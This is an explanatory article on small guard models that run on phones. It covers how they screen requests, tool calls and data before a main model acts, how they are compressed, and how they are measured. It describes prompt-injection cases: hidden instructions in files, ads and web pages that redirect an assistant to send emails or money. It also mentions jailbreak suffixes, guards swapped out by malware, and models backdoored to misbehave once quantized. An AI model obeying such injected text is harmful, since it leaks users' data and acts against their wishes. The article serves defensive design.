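# On-device guard models that screen requests for risk, permissions and data sensitivity

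## What does an on-device guard model do?

An on-device guard model is a small AI model that runs on a phone or computer and checks a request before a larger model or other software acts on it. It only checks requests, outputs or proposed actions for another system, called the main model, which does the user's task, such as writing an email or answering a question. The main model may run on the same device or on a company's servers (the cloud).

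Developers add guards because the main model's safety training can fail. *Exstill* (2026) reports that simple attacks, such as a random search for characters to append to a prompt, succeeded 100% of the time against a dozen leading models.

In 2024, Meta released Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4, an early guard model small enough to run on a phone. It reads a user's message, with or without the main model's reply, and writes "safe" or "unsafe", adding the hazard categories if the answer is "unsafe" (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024, *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*). It judges only danger. A fuller guard would also judge which permissions a request needs, how sensitive its data are, and whether a cloud model may see the request.

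Published systems usually cover part of this list. Help Net Security's *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes an open-source family of guards with separate outputs for theft of sensitive information, dangerous operations and other threats. None of its seven risk areas covers whether a request may leave the device.

### The path of one request

Suppose a user tells a phone assistant, "Email my blood test results to Dr Lee and book the earliest follow-up." In a system with a full guard, the request takes this path:

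1. The assistant hands the sentence to the guard before the main model sees it.
2. The guard returns its judgements, as labels or as probabilities.
3. Policy code, meaning ordinary program rules outside any model, turns the judgements into an action. It can let the request through, ask the user to confirm, or block it. It can also replace private details with placeholders (redaction) and choose whether a local or a cloud model does the work (routing).
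4. The main model reads the request and proposes tool calls. A tool call is a structured instruction from a model to run a function. Here the main model needs one call to open the results file, one to send an email and one to write a calendar entry.
5. The guard checks each proposed call, and the phone runs only the calls that policy code permits.
6. The results of the calls go back to the main model, which reports to the user. The guard can check that last message too.

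Policy code can get a guard's verdict through simple text matching. In *Safety Context Injection* (2026), the guard writes a short assessment in ordinary language, and a fixed pattern-matching rule extracts the label "Safe", "Unsafe" or "Controversial". The rest of the program uses the label, so it doesn't have to interpret the guard's wording.

A guard's verdict has little effect unless the program acts on it. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) tested this with 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts and a main model of 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The system intercepted 81.5% of the harmful prompts when a rejection stopped the request, but only 54.0% when the system recorded the rejection and carried on. Policy code also needs a rule for when the guard crashes or gives no answer. Code that then blocks or holds the request is said to fail closed.

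Guards run at several points because different information is available at each. A guard placed before the main model can check only the prompt, but it saves the computation that a rejected request would have used. A guard placed after the main model can check the prompt and reply together. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) gives an example of a prompt that a guard passes as safe before the main model runs but flags correctly once it has the reply. Apple screens both the input and output of the roughly 3-billion-parameter language model built into its devices. Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025) lists instructions, prompts and tool calls among the inputs that its guardrails screen.

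*MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) presents a guard that judges every action an assistant proposes on a phone's screen before the phone carries it out. Checking only the assistant's final message would be too late to stop an action such as sending an email.

### Prompt injection

Checking only the user's sentence would also miss prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in content that a model reads are meant to make it act against its user's wishes. The blood-test request is harmless, but the results file might contain an instruction in white text to send a copy to another address. The main model would read that instruction along with the test results and might propose a second email. The evidence would be in the tool call, which names a recipient the user never mentioned, and not in the user's sentence.

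Zhang and colleagues give a similar case, in which an on-screen advertisement redirects an assistant to transfer money or forward private messages. OWASP, which publishes lists of software security risks, ranked prompt injection first in its 2026 list for language-model applications. *Exstill* repeats OWASP's reason that the model has no built-in separation between instructions and data.

### Four judgements on one sentence

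Danger is low in the running example. A patient is sending a doctor something the doctor would expect to receive.

The permissions are to read a health file, send email and write to the calendar. They can be limited to one file, one recipient and one appointment. A guard that approved sending email in general would also approve the injected second message.

Sensitivity is high because the file contains the blood test results and personally identifiable information (PII), meaning data that identify a person, such as a name, address or account number. The typed sentence just names a doctor and mentions a blood test, so a guard that reads only that sentence would underrate the request's sensitivity.

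Whether a cloud model may see the request is a separate question from who receives the email. The user has chosen to share the results with Dr Lee, but not with the company that runs a cloud model. The main model can plan the task without reading the results, so the phone could send it a version with placeholders for the doctor and the file, then fill them in locally. *Guarding Your Conversations* (2025) describes a working prototype of the redaction step, in which a local model strips PII from a query before the program forwards it to ChatGPT. The decision can also have more than two outcomes. *Privacy Guard & Token Parsimony by Prompt and Context Handling and LLM Routing* (2026) sorts cloud services into four levels of trust and picks one based on the risk that remains after local cleaning.

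Small changes to the request can affect some of the four judgements without affecting the others. The answers below are illustrations, and some could reasonably differ under another policy.

| Request | Danger | Permissions needed | Data sensitivity | May a cloud model see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email my blood test results to Dr Lee and book the earliest follow-up | Low | Read one health file, send email, write to calendar | High | Only after redaction or with the user's consent |
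| Explain what a blood count measures | Low | None | Low | Yes |
| Summarise my blood test results | Low | Read one health file | High | Only after redaction or with the user's consent |
| Write a text message that tricks people into revealing their bank PIN | High | None | None | Privacy is no obstacle, but the danger is reason to block |
| Delete every entry in my calendar | Moderate, because it is hard to undo | Write to calendar | Low | Yes |

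A single risk score would put both the summary request and the scam message in the upper range, even though they need different responses. The summary request is harmless but full of private data, so it needs a local model. The scam message needs a refusal because it is dangerous, though it contains no private data. The calendar request is neither private nor malicious, and the sensible response is to ask the user to confirm.

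### Why the check runs on the device

The main argument for local checking is that a check in the cloud discloses the text it is meant to protect. A phone that sends blood test results to a server to check whether they are too sensitive to share has already shared them. Zhang and colleagues make the same objection to existing guards for phone assistants, which send every screen to the provider, including payments and medical records. OpenAI uses the argument for Privacy Filter, its model for finding and masking personal data in text. The model is small enough to run locally, so unfiltered data can stay on the device.

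On-device guard models can also screen private messages. Google DeepMind and GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, are developing a model that reads chats on Android phones and warns of likely scams. According to The Straits Times' *Google DeepMind, GovTech developing first-of-its-kind scam detection AI model for Android users*, it will cover apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, with the user's consent. *On-Device AI Against Scams* (Geewax and de Andrés, 2026) presents it as a way to intercept scams without sending chat data to the cloud. This description comes from the developers, and the product has no release date yet.

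A local guard also works offline and avoids the round trip to a server. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security for AI on phones, lists both advantages alongside privacy. Whether a local guard is faster than a cloud model depends on the guard. The fastest version of MobileGrail took a median of 4.70 seconds per check on a phone chip, the Snapdragon 8 Elite, compared with 5.11 seconds for Google's cloud model Gemini 3.8 Flash. A version that wrote out longer reasoning took 5.94 seconds. Even with the fastest version, checking the three tool calls in the blood-test request would add about 14 seconds. Guards that only pick a label can be much faster. Help Net Security reports 45 to 57 milliseconds per item for SingGuard-NSFA but doesn't name the hardware, so the figure may not hold on a phone.

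### What local checking costs

Memory is the tightest limit. Compression, including quantization (storing a model's numbers with fewer bits), shrank Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 to about 440 MB. The fastest version of MobileGrail needed 3.67 GiB of working memory, partly because it has to interpret screenshots. *Mobile AI Factory* (2026), for example, allows a spam check in a messaging app 512 MB of memory and 10.1 joules of energy. Llama Guard's file would fit within that memory limit, while MobileGrail would need more than seven times as much.

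A guard also runs far more often than most phone features, and each run uses battery power and heats the phone. *EnerInfer* (2026) says the back of a phone should stay below 42°C for comfort. A phone that gets too hot slows its processor, and *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) notes that this can increase total energy use because the work takes longer. *LLM Inference at the Edge* (2026) tested an iPhone and a Galaxy S24 Ultra under sustained load and concluded that an always-on assistant would run at the reduced, heat-limited speed if it called its model more often than once every several minutes. These tests used general language models writing text, which takes more computation than choosing a label, so they probably overstate the battery use and heat from a small guard.

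Small guards are also less accurate. In English conversations, Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 wrongly flagged 8.4% of harmless items, compared with 4.0% for a version with 8 billion parameters. In Hindi, the figures were 10.4% and 5.0%. Fedorov and colleagues add that screening for some categories, such as defamation and elections, requires current facts that a small model may not have, and that prompt injection may work on the guard itself.

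The gap is wider for actions on a screen. MobileGrail, which takes 4.70 seconds to run, blocked 71.4% of the actions that would have committed a violation, while Gemini 3.8 Flash blocked 95.5%. MobileGrail also interrupted 14.3% of harmless tasks, about twice Gemini's 7.6%. Part of the difference may come from the instructions, since only Gemini received detailed rules for each app. MobileGrail stepped in too early less often than Gemini, in 6.6% of cases compared with 13.4%.

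The remaining drawback is that the guard runs on hardware its developer does not control. Huang and colleagues describe how an attacker can extract a model from an app, alter it and put it back. Malware could use the same method to install a guard that labels every request safe. The device's owner could too, and how much that matters depends on whom the guard protects. Owners have an obvious reason to disable a guard that blocks requests to write scam messages, but little reason to disable one that keeps their blood results private. Phone makers are working on the malware problem. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) announced a sealed area for personal data that Google intends to stay secure even if an attacker takes over the operating system.

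### How to measure a guard

Researchers score a guard by comparing its flags with the correct answers. A hypothetical test might contain 1,000 requests, 100 of which are risky.

| | Guard flags it | Guard lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

- Recall is the share of truly risky items that the guard flags: 90 of 100, or 90%.
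- Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly risky: 90 of 135, or about 67%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the guard flags by mistake: 45 of 900, or 5%.
- F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives about 0.77 here. It is high only when both are high.

For sensitive data, the same measures apply to pieces of personal information instead of risky requests. OpenAI reports that Privacy Filter had a precision of 94.04% and a recall of 98.04% on one public test, for an F1 of 96%. This means the filter missed about 2 in every 100 pieces of personal data, and about 6 in every 100 pieces it marked did not match the test's answers.

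Precision depends heavily on how common risky requests are. Suppose the guard in the table is used on a phone where only 1 request in 100 is risky. Out of 10,000 requests, it still catches 90 of the 100 risky ones, but it also flags 495 harmless ones. Its precision drops to about 15%, even though its recall and false positive rate have not changed. Ordinary users send mostly harmless requests, so a false positive rate that looks small in a test can mean that most warnings are wrong.

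False positives can look arbitrary to users. In a thread on Apple's developer forum, *"FoundationModels GenerationError error 2" on iOS 26 beta 3*, the on-device guardrail rejected a sentence from a description of the television comedy *Murderbot*. An Apple engineer in the thread advised removing words that might seem unsafe, adding detail, or filing a report if the text was harmless. This is one complaint about test software, so it doesn't show how often false positives happen.

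Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies, which the table of counts cannot show. If a guard gives 100 requests an 80% chance of being risky, about 80 of them should be risky. If only 50 are, the guard is overconfident. Calibration matters because policy code often compares the probability with a threshold, for instance blocking above 90% and asking the user between 50% and 90%. Lowering a threshold catches more risky requests but also stops more harmless ones. If the guard is badly calibrated, the person setting the threshold cannot tell from its value alone how many of each to expect.

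## How is a guard model made small and fast enough for a device?

A model's size in memory is roughly its number of parameters multiplied by the space each one takes up, so developers can shrink a guard by removing parameters, storing each one in fewer bits, or both. Speed also depends on what the guard outputs, because writing an explanation takes much more computation than picking a label.

Meta's 2024 guard model, Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4, is old for this field but still a useful example because Fedorov and colleagues documented every compression step and the model's size after each one.

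### From 2.8 GB to 0.44 GB

Meta started with Llama 3.2 1B, a general language model with about 1.2 billion parameters. It reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. An embedding table turns each input token into a list of 2,048 numbers. An output layer turns the model's final list of numbers into a score for every token that could come next.

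Llama 3.2 1B uses the same parameters for the embedding table and the output layer. Meta's phone software needed a separate copy for each, which raised the total to 1.5 billion parameters, or about 2.8 GB at 16 bits per parameter.

| Step | Change | Size afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.5 billion parameters at 16 bits | 2.8 GB |
| Pruning | 16 layers cut to 12, and 8,192 hidden units per layer cut to 6,400 | 2.1 GB |
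| Quantization of the layers | 16 bits cut to 4 | 0.9 GB |
| Quantization of the embedding table | 16 bits cut to 4 | 0.5 GB |
| Smaller output layer | 128,000 possible tokens cut to 20 | 0.44 GB |

Pruning means deleting the parts of a network that contribute least. Each of the model's 16 layers takes in a list of numbers for every token and adjusts it. To find layers it could delete, Meta measured how closely each layer's output resembled its input:

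layer similarity = average of (x · y) ÷ (‖x‖ × ‖y‖)

Here x is the list that enters the layer and y is the list that leaves it. The result, called cosine similarity, is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A layer with a similarity close to 1 barely changes its input, so the model can do without it. The paper's text describes layers with low similarity as the ones that change little, which looks like a mistake.

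Each layer also contains hidden units, which compute intermediate values. Meta scored each unit by the average of its squared output, E[h²]. A unit whose output is usually near zero has little effect on the result, making it a good candidate for removal. Meta estimated both scores on a few thousand batches of 256 training examples, made the cuts, and trained the smaller network further to recover lost accuracy. The pruned model had 1.123 billion parameters.

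Quantization brought the largest saving. Four bits can represent only 16 values, in this case the whole numbers from −8 to 7. Meta divided the weights (the parameters that multiply a layer's inputs) into groups of 256 and gave each group its own scale, s:

s = largest absolute weight in the group ÷ 7.5

stored number = w ÷ s, rounded to a whole number and kept between −8 and 7

weight used in the calculation = s × stored number

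Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.30, which makes s equal to 0.04. Dividing a weight of 0.13 by s gives 3.25, which rounds to 3, so the model calculates with 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 instead of 0.13. Dividing the weight of 0.30 by s gives 7.5, which rounds up to 8. The highest number allowed is 7, so the 8 is lowered to 7 and the model uses 7 × 0.04 = 0.28.

Each of these errors is small, but the model has hundreds of millions of weights. Meta reduced the damage with quantization-aware training, which applies the rounding during training so that the weights can adapt to it. A tiny change to a weight usually leaves the rounded number unchanged, so the training process would get no signal about which way to move the weight. Meta therefore used a standard workaround, the straight-through estimator, which ignores the rounding when it works out the direction of each adjustment.

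The phone also rounds the inputs to each layer, but to 8 bits, using a new scale for each token as the model runs. Meta found that rounding the embedding table to 4 bits without any special training left accuracy largely unaffected.

A guard model's output layer can be cut because its verdicts use only a few tokens, whereas a chatbot needs its whole vocabulary. Llama Guard uses just 20 tokens: "safe", "unsafe", the numbers 1 to 14 for hazard categories, and four formatting tokens. Keeping only the connections for those tokens reduced the output layer from 262.6 million parameters to 40,960 and saved 131.3 MB.

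Meta also used distillation, which trains a small "student" model to match the probabilities of a larger "teacher". For a message that a human might simply label unsafe, the teacher might give a 70% chance of being unsafe, which also shows that the message is borderline. With Llama Guard 3-8B as the teacher, distillation raised the student's F1 by 1.3 percentage points compared with ordinary training.

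### What compression did to accuracy

In English, the compressed model did slightly better than the uncompressed 1B model, with a higher F1 (0.904 against 0.899) and a lower false positive rate (8.4% against 9.0%). Distillation probably explains the lead, since its 1.3-point gain is larger than the 0.5-point difference in F1, and Fedorov and colleagues describe distillation only for the compressed model.

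Results in other languages were worse:

| Language | F1, uncompressed | F1, compressed | False positive rate, uncompressed | False positive rate, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.939 | 0.873 | 1.2% | 7.2% |
| German | 0.851 | 0.847 | 6.0% | 13.5% |
| Italian | 0.897 | 0.897 | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Spanish | 0.840 | 0.855 | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Portuguese | 0.798 | 0.844 | 10.8% | 11.2% |
| Hindi | 0.815 | 0.782 | 8.8% | 10.4% |
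| Vietnamese | 0.819 | 0.825 | 9.9% | 13.0% |
| Indonesian | 0.875 | 0.833 | 8.3% | 12.1% |

The paper claims that the compressed model matched or beat the uncompressed one on F1 in five of these eight languages, but its figures show this in only four, which are Italian, Spanish, Portuguese and Vietnamese. The introduction also claims better false positive rates, but the two models tied in Italian and Spanish, and the compressed one wrongly flagged more harmless items in the other six languages. In French, it flagged six times as many.

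All of these figures come from Meta's internal test set. The change in French did not show up in the English score, so a developer who compresses a guard model should probably test it again in every language it will serve.

### Reading takes longer than writing

Meta ran the compressed model on a Motorola Razr phone, using the CPU rather than the AI accelerator. The model took up to 2.5 seconds to produce its first token and then generated at least 30 tokens per second.

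A "safe" verdict needs only one token and an end marker. An "unsafe" verdict with one category needs about five tokens, which take less than 0.2 seconds at that speed. If the first token takes the full 2.5 seconds, more than 90% of the wait is spent processing the request, so shortening the guard's input would save more time than shortening its verdict. Fedorov and colleagues don't give the length of their test prompt, so the wait could be longer for a request with a long document attached.

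Writing becomes expensive when the guard explains itself. At 30 tokens per second, a 100-token explanation would add more than three seconds.

### Three ways to compute a verdict

Llama Guard is a generative guard, which writes its verdict as text. After reading the request, it runs the whole network again for each further token. Text output is flexible because the same model can give a label, list several categories or explain its reasoning, but policy code has to extract the verdict from the text.

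An encoder with a classification head writes nothing. The encoder reads the request and condenses it into one list of numbers, z. The head is a small final layer that turns the list into one score per label:

scores = W × z + b

W has one row of weights for each label, and b has one fixed adjustment for each label. With a list of 2,048 numbers and five labels, the head needs only 10,245 parameters. However, the developer fixes the labels during training, so a phone maker that wanted to add "impersonates a bank" as a sixth label would have to collect examples and retrain the head.

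The program gives a decision model a request, a question in ordinary language and a fixed set of permitted answers. The model returns a probability for each answer in one forward pass, meaning a single run through the network. Abnormal, an email security company, notes in *Classifying Emails with Jev and the OpenAI Decisions API* that an answer therefore takes about as much computation as reading the input. To check whether an email "impersonates a bank", a developer would only need to add a new question and test how well the model answers it.

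| Design | Work after reading the request | How to add a new label |
|---|---|---|
| Generative guard | One more run of the network per token written | Change the instructions or retrain |
| Encoder with a classification head | One small calculation | Retrain the head |
| Decision model | One small calculation | Write a new question or option |

The designs overlap. A program can use Llama Guard as a simple decision model by comparing its scores for "safe" and "unsafe" before the model writes anything. Some decision models are also encoders. AI Central's *The Decision Engine* includes GLiNER2.5-Decide, a 340-million-parameter encoder that Fastino Labs built to run on ordinary processors. At 8 bits per parameter, it would take up about 340 MB.

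Skipping text generation saves the most time when the alternative is a long answer from a large model. In a help-desk demonstration, Snowflake's *Thinking Fast and Slow* reports a median of 78 milliseconds when a small decision model picked a stored answer, compared with 1,424 milliseconds when Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote one. Part of the gap comes from the difference in model size. A small guard that writes only "safe" would save much less time, because it already spends most of its time processing the input.

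### How decision models work

TypeSafe AI launched a decision model called Jev in September 2026, and by AI Central's count six more companies released or previewed similar products within three weeks. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), calls it a "System One" model, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive thinking. A program sends Jev a description of the situation, called the state, and one or more questions. According to the software consultancy Thoughtworks, each answer is a yes-or-no probability, a choice from a list, or a score on a scale.

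One request can combine all three. In an example from Snowflake, a single support ticket comes with questions about whether it is urgent, which team should handle it and how frustrated the customer sounds. A guard could use the same format for the blood-test request. The state would be the user's sentence and the proposed email, and the questions might look like this (the probabilities are invented):

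| Type | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Did the user ask to send this file to this recipient? | Yes: 0.97 |
| Choice | What is the most sensitive data in the email? | Health: 0.94, financial: 0.01, contact details: 0.04, none: 0.01 |
| Score | How hard would it be to undo this action? | Easy: 0.02, hard: 0.18, impossible: 0.80 |

Jev evaluates the questions in parallel, and one answer doesn't influence another, as The Indian Express' *Meet Jev, the new AI model built to make decisions* explains. This saves time but allows the answers to contradict each other. For example, one answer could be that an email contains no sensitive data, and another that sending it would expose medical records. Policy code needs rules for such cases.

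TypeSafe trained Jev with a method it calls Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions to make Jev's probabilities well calibrated. The company has not disclosed the details of Jev's architecture, so it is easier to see how a decision model can produce probabilities by looking at open models.

One of these is decider-2b, a 1.9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5-2B-Base with further training for decisions. Qwen is a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Reini, in *Decisions Are All You Need*, explains that decider-2b returns a probability distribution over option letters, such as A, B and C. A language model's output layer already scores every token that could come next, so a program can take the scores for those letters and ignore the rest. The usual formula for turning scores into probabilities is:

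probability of option i = exp(score of i) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all the options

If options A, B and C have scores of 2.1, 0.3 and −1.0, their probabilities are about 83%, 14% and 4%. The model doesn't have to generate the letter, and policy code can compare these probabilities with its thresholds.

The probabilities always add up to 100% across the listed options, even if none of the options is right. A guard that must label a file as "health" or "financial" will divide the probability between those two even when the file is a shopping list. Developers can reduce this problem by adding an option such as "none of these". Jev can choose a wrong answer from the list but can't return one outside it, and in that sense Almeida is right that it can't hallucinate. Thoughtworks warns that a badly designed list will produce confident mistakes.

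Another possible weakness is sensitivity to the order of the options. Snowflake's *Choosing the Right Jev-Class Model for Your SQL Pipeline* describes a test that reversed or shuffled the labels for 60 banking requests. Neither decider-2b nor Jev changed any answers, while Laya, another open decision model, changed four. The test was small, but it is easy to repeat with a guard's own questions.

When two options have nearly equal probabilities, tiny numerical differences between processors or software versions can also change the verdict. Reini found one test item on which decider-2b gave two options exactly the same probability, 0.4724. A guard's policy code could ask the user whenever two options are nearly tied.

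Decision models also have trouble with some kinds of question. Tech Trenches' *The First AI Model That Scared Me Can’t Write a Sentence* cites TypeSafe's own list of Jev's limits, which includes unreliable counting and lower accuracy on multi-step questions. Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs* adds that irrelevant information in the state lowers accuracy. A guard built this way should therefore receive only facts relevant to the question, which also shortens the reading time.

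Jev can't serve as an on-device guard because it runs only on remote servers. Tev1, an experimental model from Together AI, is a local alternative. Eisele (2026), in *LangChain4j Decision Models*, ran the 4-billion-parameter version on an Apple M4 Max computer. Tev1 accepts requests in Jev's format, so Eisele could run software written for Jev with a model on his own machine. The download was about 4.5 GB at 8 bits per parameter, roughly ten times the size of Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4. Eisele used Tev1 to check tool calls and left exact rules to ordinary code. This division is sensible because the model approved a refund for the wrong amount.

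### Memory in the newer models

Most of the small decision models have about 2 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, a model that size takes up about 1 GB, twice the 512 MB that *Mobile AI Factory* allows for a spam check. GLiNER2.5-Decide would fit within that limit even at 8 bits per parameter.

The vocabulary accounts for much of a model's size. Qwen lists 248,320 tokens for Qwen3.5-2B, each stored as 2,048 numbers. That is about 509 million parameters, or a quarter of the model. The model card *Qwen3.5-2B* describes a version for Apple devices that takes up 2.4 GB, with most weights stored at 8 bits and the output layer at 16. The output layer takes up about 1 GB of that.

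A decision model needs only a few of those output scores, so developers can make the same kind of cut that Meta made in Llama Guard. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, did this with Strands Decider 2B. AI Central reports that AWS replaced the text-writing layer of Qwen3.5-2B with a "pointer head" of about 1 million parameters. A pointer head generally scores items in the model's input, here the permitted answers, rather than every token in a vocabulary.

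Removing the output layer saves hundreds of megabytes if the software keeps separate copies of the same numbers for the output layer and the embedding table, as Meta's did. If they share one copy, removing the output layer saves computation but no storage, because the model still needs the embedding table to read text.

### Timings on phones, laptops and servers

Developers often advertise decision models as fast enough for a phone, but most published timings come from larger machines. The figures below also measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the models.

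| Hardware | Model | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|
| Phone processor (Motorola Razr) | Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 | Up to 2.5 seconds to the first token, then at least 30 tokens per second |
| iPhone graphics chip | Qwen3.5-2B, a general model | Writes 19–21 tokens per second |
| Mac graphics chip | Qwen3.5-2B, a general model | Writes 127 tokens per second |
| Unspecified local hardware | THIS/THAT, 1.88 billion parameters | About 31 milliseconds per decision |
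| Consumer graphics card | Strands Decider 2B | About 115 milliseconds per decision |
| Server graphics card (Nvidia A10G) | decider-2b | Median of 103 milliseconds per decision |
| TypeSafe's servers | Jev | 70–500 milliseconds per response |

The 31-millisecond figure for THIS/THAT comes from a company press release, *Flock.io Launches AI Decision Model Built on Qwen for Edge Deployment* (2026). The release promotes the model for smartphones and laptops but doesn't specify which device produced that figure. The accuracy tests ran on laptops, so the timing tests probably did too.

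A rough calculation suggests that a phone would be much slower. The time a model takes to read a request grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters in its layers. Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 has about 0.6 billion parameters in its layers, and a model based on Qwen3.5-2B has about 1.4 billion. If Llama Guard takes 2.5 seconds to read a request on the Razr's processor, the larger model would take nearly 6 seconds to read the same text.

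A graphics chip alone might not solve the problem. The iPhone version of Qwen3.5-2B processes input one token at a time, so it may process input no faster than it generates output. At 20 tokens per second, a check with 200 tokens of text would take 10 seconds. Software that processes many tokens at once should be much faster. These are estimates, but they are far enough from 31 or 103 milliseconds that a developer should not assume laptop or server timings will hold on a phone.

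### Adapters

A guard that makes four judgements would need 4 GB of memory if it used a separate 1 GB model for each. It needs less memory if it uses one base model with adapters, which are small sets of added weights that change a model's behaviour without altering the base model. The phone keeps the base model in memory and switches adapters depending on the judgement it needs.

The most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It adds the product of two thin tables to one of the model's large tables of weights:

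adapted weights = W + B × A

If W has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, it contains about 4.2 million weights. B has 2,048 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 2,048 columns. The developer chooses r, which is called the rank. With a rank of 8, A and B together contain 32,768 weights, or 0.8% of the number in W. For a model with 2 billion parameters, an adapter of that rank would take up roughly 20 MB.

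A higher rank allows larger changes in behaviour but takes up more space. AI Central reports that the internet company Cloudflare used a rank of 256 to turn a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model into a decision model. For the table in the example, a rank of 256 would add 25% more weights, so four such adapters would be as large as the original table.

Adapters also make updates easier. When a new kind of scam appears, a developer could send phones a new 20 MB adapter without replacing the base model or changing how the guard judges permissions. If the phone already has a local main model in memory, the guard could use it as its base, although both would then have the same weaknesses.

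There is less evidence about adapters on phones than about adapters in general. MPost's *Tether Data Unveils QVAC Fabric LLM Inference And Fine-Tuning Framework* (2025) describes software that can train and run LoRA adapters on common phone graphics chips. The article is based on a company announcement and concerns general language models, not guards.

The main drawback of switching adapters is delay. Each adapter changes the calculations inside the network, so the phone generally has to process the request again for every judgement. If one pass takes 2.5 seconds, four adapters would take about 10 seconds. A decision model that makes all four judgements together could avoid most of that delay by processing the request once, but the judgements would then all depend on the same weights.

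## How does a guard judge whether a request is dangerous?

A guard judges danger by comparing text with a policy, a written description of what the developer wants to stop. Developers use "risk" for three different problems, and a guard can detect each one only if it receives the right text.

| Risk | Example on a phone | Text the guard needs |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | A user asks for a text message that tricks people into revealing their bank PIN | The user's message, and the reply if the guard also checks output |
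| Prompt injection | A user asks for a summary of a restaurant's website, and hidden text on the page tells the assistant to forward the user's recent emails | The text of the web page |
| Harmful action | A user asks the assistant to free up storage, and the main model proposes deleting every photo | The proposed tool call, the user's request and often the results of earlier tool calls |

These risks can overlap. *AgentDoG* (2026) classifies incidents by where the risk came from, what the assistant did wrong and what harm followed. In the restaurant example, the risk comes from the hidden instruction, and the assistant's mistake is forwarding the emails. A guard could catch the attack in the web page or in the proposed tool call. The storage example has no attacker, so a guard that looks only for injected instructions would miss the risk.

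Many guards don't receive all of this text. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a guard for Russian and English that judges one message at a time. The guard can't catch an instruction in a document that the program never passes to it.

A guard that checks actions has a similar problem if it can't read the results of earlier tool calls. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) tested a model that reviewed tool calls flagged by an earlier check. The reviewer wrongly cleared only 1 of 238 malicious calls. But it couldn't read earlier results, so it couldn't verify where a detail such as an email address had come from, and it tended to keep the flag.

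### From a written policy to a score

Qwen3Guard, which Alibaba released in 2025, is a well-documented example of a guard model built from a policy. Its smallest version has 600 million parameters. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) lists nine categories of harm, including violence, self-harm, personal information and copyright, each with a short definition. The policy also defines three labels. "Unsafe" means harmful in most situations, "safe" means harmless in most situations, and "controversial" means that whether something is harmful depends on the context or on whom you ask.

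A policy reflects its developer's choices. Alibaba's policy for Qwen3Guard includes a category for false information about government actions, historical events and public figures. On Alibaba's own test of politically sensitive Chinese prompts, the smallest Qwen3Guard model had an F1 of 84.3%, compared with 19.8% for Llama Guard 3-8B, which is 13 times its size. Meta trained Llama Guard on a different policy, so the gap probably reflects what each developer wanted to stop more than how capable the models are.

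To turn the definitions into training examples, Alibaba collected a few prompts for each category and had language models write more, sometimes around a given keyword. It also created pairs of similar sentences with different labels, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the guard wouldn't learn to treat the word "make" as a warning sign. The full training set has more than 1.19 million examples.

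Larger Qwen models labelled much of this data by voting. Alibaba compared their labels with human labels and measured an F1 above 90%, so some of the training labels are wrong. A guard can tolerate a fair number of such errors. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) found that the F1 of a 395-million-parameter encoder fell by about 0.8 percentage points for every 10% of its training labels that were deliberately corrupted.

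To find controversial examples, Alibaba trained a strict guard and a lenient one on different mixes of safe and unsafe examples. Each guard then labelled examples it had not trained on. If the two labels differed, Alibaba marked the example as controversial.

The finished guard produces a label or a probability, and policy code decides where to draw the line. Qwen3Guard has a strict mode, which counts controversial items as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts them as safe. The better mode depends on the test:

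- On ToxicChat, an English test with fairly lenient labels, the smallest Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 77.7% in loose mode and 65.1% in strict mode.
- On eight categories of harmful Chinese text in *CHILLGuard* (2026), the same model averaged 49.1% in loose mode and 76.4% in strict mode.

A guard may also need a new threshold when a developer applies it to a new policy. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) used guards trained on harmful content to look for compliance violations. At their usual thresholds, the guards caught only 8% to 22% of the violations. Adjusting the threshold raised the F1 of Llama Guard 3 1B from 31% to 62% without retraining. The model had already scored many violations higher than harmless items, but not high enough to trigger a flag.

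### LiteLMGuard

In *LiteLMGuard*, Nakka, Dani and colleagues (2025) tested a much smaller guard on real phones. They wanted to protect people who chat with small language models that run locally. These models usually need quantization to fit on a phone, and earlier research had found that quantization can weaken a model's safety training. An attacker could also publish a model that behaves well at full precision but gives harmful answers once someone quantizes it. A user who downloaded such a model could get dangerous instructions just by asking for them. LiteLMGuard is separate from the main model, so it can still block these requests.

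The training data consist of 2,440 prompts in 61 categories of harm, with 20 prompts in each category that a chatbot should answer and 20 that it should refuse. The researchers got the prompts by asking GPT-4o, through ChatGPT, to list questions that it could and could not answer. The labels therefore come from GPT-4o, and the paper doesn't describe any human check of them.

Keyword rules did not work well on varied questions, so the researchers compared seven small neural networks. They trained four from scratch and adapted three that others had already trained on general text. The table shows the three adapted networks and the most accurate of the other four.

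| Model | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
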